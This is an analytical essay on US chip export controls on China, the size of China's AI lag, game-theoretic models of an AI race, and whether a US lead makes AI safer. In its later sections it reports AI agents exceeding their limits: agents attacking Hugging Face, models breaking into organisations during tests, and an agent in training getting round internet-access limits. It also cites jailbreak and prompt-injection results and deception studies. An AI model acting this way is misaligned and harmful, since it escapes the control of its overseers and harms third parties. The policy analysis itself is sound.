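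Chinese models compare less well with American ones on harder tests. The institute and its American counterpart jointly examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test used 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages, and measured how far a model could get towards exploiting each one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the best American models averaged 76.2 per cent and that Kimi K3 was far behind, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. Distillation trains a model on another model's answers, and could well pass on the common skills but not the rarest ones.

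By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the performance gap has "effectively closed". It found that the best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March and that the two countries had swapped the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). Epoch's index shows no such swaps. A percentage lead is also hard to interpret, because a few points may mean nothing on an easy test but take a year to gain on a hard one.

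Even converting a difference in scores into months isn't straightforward. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that models improve in jumps, so the follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier leaders. The lag looks too short if counted from the better of the two and too long if counted from the worse. Different methods can also give very different lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models behind closed ones since January 2026 at four months and their average deficit at 8 points. But it also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months.

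China is about half a year behind, though the gap could be considerably shorter or longer. Whether the second half of premise 4 holds depends on what "succeed" means. China can very probably build whatever American laboratories build, some months later. There is much less evidence that it could build it first, since following is easier than leading and Chinese laboratories have always had someone to follow.

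### How far behind China is in chips

China trails the US by far more in chips than in models. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which projected that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. This measure multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation.

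These projections assume that both companies deliver what they have planned, and Huawei's production is harder to verify. They also compare only one Chinese company with one American company, leaving out other Chinese chipmakers and the foreign chips that China buys, rents or smuggles, as well as the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Anthropic cites another study of the computing power available to each country, which estimates that the United States would have about eleven times as much as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

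Huawei's output can grow even as its share falls. If Nvidia tripled its output and Huawei raised its own by half, Huawei's share would fall from 4 to 2 per cent. This matters for the military argument, because the number of chips an army needs for its drones and missiles doesn't depend on how many Nvidia sells.

According to Anthropic, the heads of leading Chinese laboratories call compute their main constraint, blame the export controls and worry about falling further behind. An executive at one large Chinese cloud company said that supplying the controlled chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Executives have reason to exaggerate the shortage, since it excuses models that trail American ones and complaining might bring more chips. But their complaints are more believable because they contradict the official Chinese line that the controls are futile.

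Chinese companies' chip orders are better evidence. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the controls allow, at a combined list price above $35 billion. They would be unlikely to spend that much on weaker chips if they had enough good ones.

### Why a tenth of the chips can mean only seven months

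These two gaps look inconsistent, but a little arithmetic reconciles them. Suppose that "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year in the leading laboratories' largest training runs. A laboratory whose largest run has a tenth of the leader's effective compute is then one year behind. More generally:

lag in months = 12 × log₁₀(leader's training run ÷ follower's training run)

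Suppose an American laboratory has 100 units of compute and a Chinese one has 10. The American laboratory has many customers and experiments, so it puts only 20 units into its largest training run. The Chinese laboratory puts in 5, half of what it has. Its run is therefore a quarter the size of the American one, even though it has a tenth of the compute. If a tenfold gap in training compute means a lag of one year, a fourfold gap means about seven months, since log₁₀(4) is about 0.6. If copying American methods and outputs makes the Chinese run twice as effective, the lag falls below four months.

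This leaves the Chinese laboratory with 5 units for experiments and customers, while the American one has 80. The frontier lag therefore understates the effect of a chip shortage. A government with a nearly equal model but a sixteenth of the capacity to run it can put far fewer AI researchers or hackers to work, and the fear of a Chinese lead is largely about how many of them China could deploy.

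The same formula suggests that it is hard to get a very long lead from chip controls alone. A 12-month lead requires a training run ten times as large as the follower's, and a 24-month lead requires one a hundred times as large. Halving the follower's compute adds less than four months. These results depend on the assumed growth rate. At fivefold growth a year, the fourfold shortfall would mean a lead of ten months instead of seven. The formula also leaves out any extra help the leader gets from AI that does research. Still, it helps explain why Anthropic, which hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, wants to stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models as well as from buying chips.

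### Smuggled chips

Anthropic blames leaks for how close China has stayed, and smuggling is the most plainly illegal of them. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China. Prosecutors think they can prove a scheme of that size, though a charge is not a conviction. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, roughly the unofficial price of an H200 server in autumn 2025, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips. That is enough for a very large training run, but only about a ninth of the number of chips later waiting in Hong Kong.

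Other cases are less certain. According to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*, American authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia products, for more than a year on suspicion of smuggling, but nobody has proved it. Anthropic cites American officials and press reports for the claim that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. Some banned chips do seem to reach China, since CNA's source said sellers there were offering Blackwell servers for more than 20 million yuan each.

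Tracking chips could make smuggling harder. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, Eastland reports. But around the time of Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use Nvidia's tracking software. Smugglers might defeat such software by never connecting a server to the internet, though they would then have trouble renting the server out.

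### Rented chips

Renting chips abroad has probably mattered more, and for years it was largely legal because American law controlled the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres, using American chips they could not have imported. Anthropic lists this under "illicit and evasive" access, but "evasive" describes it much better than "illicit".

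The Commerce Department acted against remote access to US AI chips abroad on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based in China or have a parent company there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as the equivalent of about 750 H200s, far fewer than a leading laboratory uses to train its best model. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

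The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Their owner needs permission to start renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already had such customers when the rule took effect on 19 November got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether some of the earlier arrangements were legal.

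The rule is a partial ban. Officials will consider each application separately, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and systems that recommend products and videos are exempt. A Chinese company could also try to rent a few hundred chips in each of many unconnected data centres. That would work well enough for serving customers but poorly for training a large model, because chips training the same model have to exchange data constantly. The rule may therefore mainly restrict training, provided that data centres find out who really owns their customers.

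### Copied answers

Distillation needs no smuggling and relatively few chips. Anthropic supports its accusation against Chinese laboratories with admissions from China. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation the "back door" that the laboratories' business depends on, and a former ByteDance researcher described it as a shortcut that saves them from building their own supply of training data. These admissions are decent evidence that distillation happens, but they don't show how much worse Chinese models would be without it, and outsiders can't easily work that out from a finished model.

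Critics mostly dispute the remedy and the language. In ChinAI, Ding cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that Anthropic's broad wording could harm America's own AI industry. American companies and universities also train models on other models' outputs, so a badly drafted ban could apply to graduate students as well as Chinese laboratories. Ding also doubts that Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated half a million books, is the right company to complain about copying.

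The law on distillation seems unsettled, since Anthropic asks Congress to clarify that "distillation attacks" are illegal. Opening accounts under false names breaks a company's terms of service and may well be fraud, but it is less clear that training a model on the answers is illegal. Anthropic could act against the accounts whatever Congress decides. It also observes that distillation requires a minimum amount of compute, which gives it another reason to support chip controls.

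### The lag without controls

No study can yet show how far behind China would be without US restrictions. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls. ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rule and set off an investment boom that was far bigger in the United States, so it is almost impossible to separate the effects of the controls from those of the boom by date. Chinese companies also had less money to spend, and nobody knows how many more chips they would have bought without the controls.

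In the example of the two laboratories, how much of the seven-month gap the controls caused depends on that unknown number. If the Chinese laboratory could have afforded 20 units instead of 10 and still put half into training, it would have been under four months behind, and the controls would account for the other three and a half. If it could have afforded 40, it would have matched the American training run, and the controls would account for all seven months. If it could never have afforded more than 10, they would account for none of the gap.

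Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and blames leaks for China being only seven months behind, while a critic can take the same lag as evidence that the controls have failed. The November rule should help settle this disagreement. If leaks explain the small lag, it should grow during 2027 and 2028 as rented chips become harder to get. If it stays near seven months while officials enforce the rule well, Anthropic's explanation will look much weaker. But Beijing's own refusal of H200s could also lengthen the lag, so a longer lag wouldn't be enough to show that leaks were the cause.

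### Lost sales and lost leverage

The restrictions have so far cost Nvidia little in sales. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts its licensed sales to China at about 2 per cent of quarterly revenue. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Kress said that it would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips. She is probably right while chips are scarce, but if demand for AI falls, losing Chinese customers will reduce Nvidia's revenue.

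Restrictions may cost allies proportionally more than they cost the United States. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China. Under the Match Act, American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then impose controls on foreign companies anyway. The United States would in effect ask the Dutch to give up a far larger share of their leading technology company's revenue than H200 chip sales to China ever contributed to Nvidia's.

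The loss of leverage is harder to measure. In a crisis, the United States can cut off a Chinese laboratory's access to Nvidia chips rented in Malaysia, but not to Huawei chips at home. Ding worries that controls push companies to rearrange their supply chains so that future controls can't reach them, which means that Washington can use this threat at full strength only once. The controls also worsen relations with Beijing, which promised countermeasures after the November rule.

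### Faster self-sufficiency

Anthropic says there is "little evidence" that China's drive to make its own chips will challenge American and allied leadership, and points out that Chinese chipmakers remain stuck despite enormous subsidies. The cloud executive who wanted American chips also dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's push for self-sufficiency.

This doesn't quite answer the objection that controls make China try harder and catch up sooner. China does seem to be trying harder, since its national chip fund grew after each round of controls. Projections for Huawei suggest that the extra effort has not yet brought the company any closer to Nvidia, but a chip industry takes a long time to build, and four years is early to judge.

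Ding thinks whether the controls are worthwhile depends on when powerful AI arrives. If AI makes little difference to national power for a decade or more, the harm from a faster Chinese chip industry grows and the benefit of the controls shrinks. Suppose the controls keep Chinese laboratories an extra six months behind until the early 2030s, but lead China to make all the chips it needs by 2035 instead of 2040. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, the United States has the extra six months when they matter, and China's earlier chip independence makes little difference. If it arrives in 2037, China will already have its own chips, whereas without the controls it might still have been buying them from Nvidia.

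Nobody knows that date, so nobody can say with confidence whether the controls were worthwhile. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up AI research makes an early date somewhat more likely, which strengthens Anthropic's case. But even someone who shares Ding's doubts has more reason to regret that the controls were introduced than to lift them now, because Beijing's refusal of H200s suggests that lifting them wouldn't make China dependent on American chips again.

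Withholding chips from China gives Huawei customers, while withholding chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. Someone who worries mainly about China becoming self-sufficient in chips could therefore want to sell it second-tier chips but refuse it the machines. That was a coherent policy while Beijing was willing to buy the chips. Now that it mostly refuses them, Washington can still do most to slow the growth of China's own chip industry by restricting the machines. Restrictions on maintenance matter too, because the machines break down and need parts. Eastland reports that the latest version of the Match Act no longer forbids foreign companies from servicing restricted tools in China and instead makes them ask for American permission.

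## Whether a larger American lead makes AI safer

If restriction works, it keeps Chinese laboratories further behind American ones. Many supporters believe this would also make AI safer, because a leader with a large lead can take the time to test its models properly instead of hurrying to stay ahead. Amodei's idea of spending six months of a two-year lead on safety work depends on this belief. If the belief is right, restriction has a benefit even if Beijing would never misuse AI, and premise 6, that restriction does less harm than it prevents, becomes much easier to defend.

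Extra time would probably help safety researchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each model before a more capable one replaces it. Some people reply that safety researchers need the most advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slower progress would slow them down too. That may be true, but much safety research involves testing models for dangerous behaviour, and a warning is of little use if a company is under too much competitive pressure to stop. A lead therefore helps safety most if it makes companies willing to stop.

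### Lead and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

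A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The follower can win only by cutting its safety below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, and its expected payoff is then just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s. Cutting corners doesn't pay as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses:

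safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

In this model, a larger lead makes AI safer if enmity stays the same. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If restriction raises the lead to 0.3, safety rises to 0.6. But if restriction also makes the follower more hostile, raising enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. Restriction helps only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Here the lead grows by half, so the benefit disappears if enmity reaches 0.75.

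Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity toward its rivals, but their derivation uses only the follower's. If the US leads, the relevant enmity is China's, meaning how bad Chinese officials think an American success would be. Chip controls probably make them more afraid of it, and official American talk of "global dominance" surely does. If the American government managed to reassure them, it could be more cautious with the same lead.

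The lead in the formula is also the gap between the best team and the second best, and at present both are American companies. In an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, published before DeepSeek released R1, Sihao Huang guessed that engineers at Google DeepMind worried more about Anthropic and OpenAI than about Chinese companies. If he is still right, slowing Alibaba would not change the gap that determines how careful the leader can be. Restricting China's AI would lead to more caution only if American companies first agreed to slow down together, or if their government made them. The size of their lead over China would then matter, because it would determine how long they could all wait.

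The model's results on the number of teams give some support to restriction. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 75 per cent with three teams and 67 per cent with two, because the gap between the top two teams is usually wider when there are fewer competitors. Removing China from the race might therefore reduce the risk a little. But halving enmity among all three teams would reduce it further, to 53 per cent. These percentages come from made-up inputs, so little besides their order is meaningful.

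Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. Suppose two teams are bitter enemies (enmity of 1), and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose complete safety. The average chance of disaster is 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public. A team that doesn't know how close the race is can't tell whether cutting corners would win it. Public rankings of AI models, which appear almost weekly, may therefore do some harm, though governments also need them to anticipate danger.

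The paper notes that its model leaves out uncertainty about capabilities, different levels of enmity towards different rivals, and races that develop over time. The model also fixes capabilities from the start, so a team can get ahead only by taking more risk, not by buying more chips. Enmity is capped at 1, the level at which a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, though someone who thinks that losing means permanent tyranny might consider it worse. The most important omission here may be profit. The leader in the model can spend its lead only on safety, while a real company can use it to win customers.

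### To race or not to race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model a simpler choice, in which two countries each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. They begin with the payoffs as a supporter of racing might see them, then change one number at a time to reflect their objections. The table shows one country's payoffs, and the other country faces the same ones.

| Version | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
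|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Restraint is worth more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The case for racing assumes that a country whose rival holds back gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is the better choice either way, so both countries race and get 2 each, though they would each have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both sides seem to feel this pressure, and Lawfare, an American publication on security law, describes a fear in both capitals that slowing down could mean losing out.

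Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, and cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. This makes the outcome worse without changing either side's best choice, since letting the other side win is still worth only 0. Warning two governments that their race is dangerous won't stop it unless they come to think a mutual race is worse than losing, which would put its value below 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that human extinction might be that bad, but they leave it out of their numbers.

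They next argue that winning might not bring dominance, and cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true in the strict sense, because holding back is now just as good as racing if the rival also holds back. But the change achieves very little, because racing is still better if the rival races, so a country with even a slight doubt that its rival will hold back should race.

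The last change, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, is the one that matters. A country now does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below two-thirds. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted to chase a hare alone. The last change alone would have ended the dilemma, but a country would then have done better by holding back only if it put the chance of its rival racing below one-third.

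So the argument depends on mutual restraint being worth more than winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify giving restraint the higher number by saying that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. Someone who doubts that China and the United States can cooperate will reject this and still see a reason to race. Their stronger argument, which Arbel and Tokson also make, is that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

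### When restraint is stable

None of those payoffs shows what happens when one country holds the other back. A model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, makes this easier to work out. Two countries each choose between a cautious pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk, and one of them gets AGI first. The model uses four quantities:

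- A is the value of getting AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second.
- x is the chance, less than one-half, that a cautious country comes first when its rival accelerates.
- c is the cost each country bears from the added risk if either of them accelerates.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x. This extra chance is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to it, and costs it c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. Mutual caution is stable if

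(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.3 × 60 = 18. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate. If it is 25, neither wants to accelerate alone, but each will still accelerate if it expects the other to. In the model, the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so joining a rival that has already accelerated adds no further harm. Abraham and colleagues accept that this would change if a second accelerating country added enough to the risk. In this example, it would have to add more than 18 to the shared cost.

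The two countries are equals in the RAND model, but the same reasoning applies to unequal ones. Suppose chip controls leave China so far behind that accelerating would raise its chance of coming first by only 0.15 instead of 0.3. China's gain from accelerating would fall from 18 to 9, which is less than the shared cost of 10, so it would no longer have a reason to accelerate alone. The United States would also gain little from accelerating, because it would already be very likely to win at a cautious pace. This is a better argument for restriction than the claim that a leader can be careful and still win, because both countries would have a reason to slow down.

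This works only if restriction doesn't make coming second much worse. If Chinese leaders decided that the United States would use AGI against them, and B fell from 40 to 20, accelerating would be worth 0.15 × 80 = 12 to China, and the dilemma would return. Blocking distillation could have a similar effect, because a country that can copy the winner's AI within months loses little by coming second and has less reason to race. Amodei's promise to share AI's benefits in science and medicine would make coming second less bad, if Beijing believed it.

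AGI probably won't arrive as soon as two governments choose their policies, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries play in rounds. AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and the countries then earn interim returns from whatever AI they have. If each country keeps to one pace throughout, mutual caution is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

Here C is the interim return when both countries are cautious, and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone. In the first example, with a shared cost of 10, the part in square brackets is 8. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, C must exceed F by about 0.9 per round. If the chance is 50 per cent, C must exceed F by 8. Restraint therefore gets harder to maintain as AGI gets closer. A cautious AI industry also seems unlikely to earn more than an accelerated one, unless accidents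 scare away the accelerated industry's customers.

Restraint is easier to sustain if countries can retaliate. Suppose both start cautiously, and each will accelerate permanently once the other does. A country that breaks the arrangement then has a head start for only one round. If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, the condition for restraint becomes (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c. In the example, restraint now holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below 56 per cent.

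A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice that its rival is cheating and to respond. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each month, it has a 46 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 71 per cent chance within two. In the example, both sides would keep restraining themselves if each could detect and respond to cheating within a year, but not if that took two years.

Both sides would also have to agree on what the risks are. Abraham and colleagues assume that they do, but admit that different beliefs could lead to different choices. If the American government put the shared cost at 25 and the Chinese government put it at 10, they would expect different payoffs from the same choices. Abraham and colleagues also treat each country as one player that can tell its companies what to do, which is truer of China than of the United States.

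### What American companies have done with their lead

American companies have led Chinese ones in AI for years, so we can look at how they used that lead. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since that year, according to Epoch AI. American companies could therefore have paused for six months and probably kept their lead over China, but none did. A company that paused alone would have fallen behind its American rivals, which fits the view that the companies were mostly racing each other.

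Anthropic went further than most AI companies towards promising to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each one required, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

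On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that dropped the firm commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) said that the old policy had shortcomings, and that the new one would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more open. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

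In a post explaining the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone at Anthropic who had pushed for it writes that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post also acknowledges that Anthropic had let people think the promise was binding. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. Anthropic continued its safety research, and an April entry in its log of policy changes says that it had launched the ambitious research projects it had planned.

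The new policy is close to a written version of the claim that a lead makes developers more cautious, and it is good evidence that people in these companies believe it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a similar clause, which allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A reckless Chinese release could therefore weaken American safeguards even if China was still behind, which counts in favour of restriction. But a reckless American release could have the same effect, and chip controls on China can't prevent one.

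The pauses of 2026 are more encouraging. During a cybersecurity test in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests.

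Both companies kept releasing models, however. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it described its pauses. Two days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, although it had just put the model in its highest category of cybersecurity risk. The launch was not reckless, since OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, but the company still chose to release a restricted version rather than wait.

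OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the pause covered training, testing and any tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised.

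OpenAI shelved a finished model, which is expensive and is the clearest case so far of an American company giving up speed for safety. Supporters of restriction can argue that it was able to do this because China was about half a year behind. That may have helped, but OpenAI stopped even though its American rivals were much closer. Each pause followed an embarrassing accident. OpenAI probably stopped mainly because it could no longer claim to control its own agents, and a company in that position may stop whether its lead is large or small. The pauses were also all short or of no fixed length, which is far from a policy of using six months of a lead for safety.

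Being ahead of China does not mainly make American companies cautious. They were just as far ahead before the accidents, and they still gave powerful agents too much access to the internet. A larger lead would give them more time, but experience suggests that, left to themselves, they would use most of it to compete with one another. Anyone who wants the lead to make AI safer therefore has to support rules or agreements that make American companies slow down together.

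### How careful Chinese laboratories are

A smaller American lead would be more worrying if Chinese laboratories were much less careful than American ones. The best-known evidence of such a gap comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government agency that tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When the testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also about twelve times as likely as those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on.

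CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, so it may have wanted DeepSeek to do badly. But the gap is too large for that to explain it. DeepSeek's own results were more favorable. In its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, the company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that the filters on its own service made it much safer. Those filters don't help if someone downloads the model and runs it elsewhere.

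Chinese companies also publish less about dangerous capabilities. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that had organised the 2023 letter, graded eight AI companies on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+ and Google DeepMind got C. The Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek got D and Alibaba got D−, but the American companies xAI and Meta also got D. The grades suggest a difference between three careful American companies and the other five as much as a difference between countries.

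Later results are mixed. In a comparison of how often open-weight models deceive people, Zhipu's GLM-5 had the lowest rate, 14.5 per cent, against 47 and 59 per cent for two OpenAI models. This is evidence against the theory that Chinese models learn to lie because their makers train them to censor political topics. It doesn't show that Zhipu is more careful than OpenAI, because the two OpenAI models are small and much less capable than the company's best. In LieCraft, a game that rewards players for hiding their roles, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o also deceived more skilfully than any Chinese model tested, though all of these models are now old.

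The Chinese government worries about extreme risks from AI as well as political content. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found growing evidence that Chinese scientists and officials shared Western concerns about these risks. Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics* describes a September 2025 government framework that warned of extremists and terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But publishing a framework doesn't ensure that models are tested. Beijing has also become more enthusiastic about AI. After DeepSeek's success, it encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

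Chinese laboratories are probably less careful than the best American ones, and it would be worse if one of them were leading today. But some of the difference may come from being behind. A laboratory that is short of chips and struggling to catch up has little computing power to spare for safety tests. Restriction could therefore keep Chinese models weaker but make them less safe. That might be worthwhile, because a weak model with poor safeguards can usually do less damage than a powerful one. It is less worthwhile once the weaker model can help someone build a weapon, because users anywhere can download it.

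### Whether Beijing would stop a dangerous system sooner

Victor Shih, who studies Chinese politics at the University of California San Diego, has reversed the usual comparison by arguing that China's approach to AI is more cautious than America's. In the May 2025 interview *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, Patel asked him what Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who oversees technology, wanted from AI. Shih pointed to a speech at Davos in which Ding said that China couldn't go all out on AI without knowing where the brakes were. Shih thought this very different from the American approach, in which companies keep investing to reach AGI as soon as possible.

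The party's reason is selfish. Shih says it fears that someone abroad or in its own ranks will use AI to take its power. He expects it to place people in government agencies and companies to stop an AI system if necessary. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek's headquarters already has such a team, because every major Chinese internet company has one. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes an official statement that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American research institute that wants a halt to superintelligence, has reason to welcome such statements, but this one fits Shih's account.

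This is a serious argument, because a party that has spent decades guarding against rivals may well treat a very capable AI as another rival. It could want control over its machines without caring about humanity. The party can also overrule a company in a day, while an American president who wanted to stop a training run would probably have to fight a company in court. And the party has shown that it will accept enormous economic costs. In the same interview, Shih said that it would accept slower growth for a couple of years, and even deaths, to preserve its power.

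The weakness is that the party appears to watch mainly for political threats. When Patel asked what would make officials pull the plug, Shih's example was AI-generated material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, spreading faster than censors could remove it. PBS's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* describes similar priorities at a meeting in Beijing, which discussed AI together with the need to "safeguard political security". A system with dangerous goals might never mention Falun Gong and might seem polite, loyal and very useful, so the censors would have no reason to stop it.

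The same motive could also make the party keep a dangerous system running. If an AI helped the party watch its opponents, switching it off would mean giving up power, which Shih says the party hates to do. Officials might also be slow to report problems. Shih describes meetings in which nobody dares to disagree with Xi, so an engineer would need unusual courage to tell him that his favourite project is out of control. American engineers can resign and talk to journalists, though they don't always do so in time.

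A team with the power to stop a system must first notice the danger. OpenAI could have switched off its agents at any time, but they attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and the company did not realize until 20 July that they were probably responsible. A party official at DeepSeek could easily be just as slow to notice, and could not stop copies of a model that DeepSeek had already published.

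Shih's argument therefore gives some reason to fear a Chinese lead less, but not enough to prefer one. It is more useful as an objection to the idea that American leadership is safe by default. While American companies are ahead, the most dangerous systems will probably appear first in their data centres, where the party's controls don't apply and American controls depend mostly on the companies themselves.

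## How governments might act when a threshold seems near

A capability threshold is the level at which governments believe an AI system would sharply shift the balance of power. If a system in one of those data centres seemed to reach it, officials in Washington and Beijing might have only weeks to decide what to do. Nobody knows what they would decide, probably including the officials themselves. No government has been in this position, so the evidence is limited to a theory about why states attack rising rivals, a few war games, and some much smaller shocks in 2026. How governments would act still matters a great deal for premise 6, because a policy that makes war between nuclear powers even slightly more likely has to prevent a lot of harm to be worthwhile.

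### Recognising the threshold

On 20 September 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. Soviet scientists had already exploded their first bomb three weeks earlier. American aircraft had picked up radioactive dust from the explosion, which soon revealed the mistake, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

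AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test. A large training run uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that satellites can detect, but neither shows what the finished model can do. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others. If he is right, there may be no single day when a country crosses the threshold, and two competent analysts could disagree about whether it already has.

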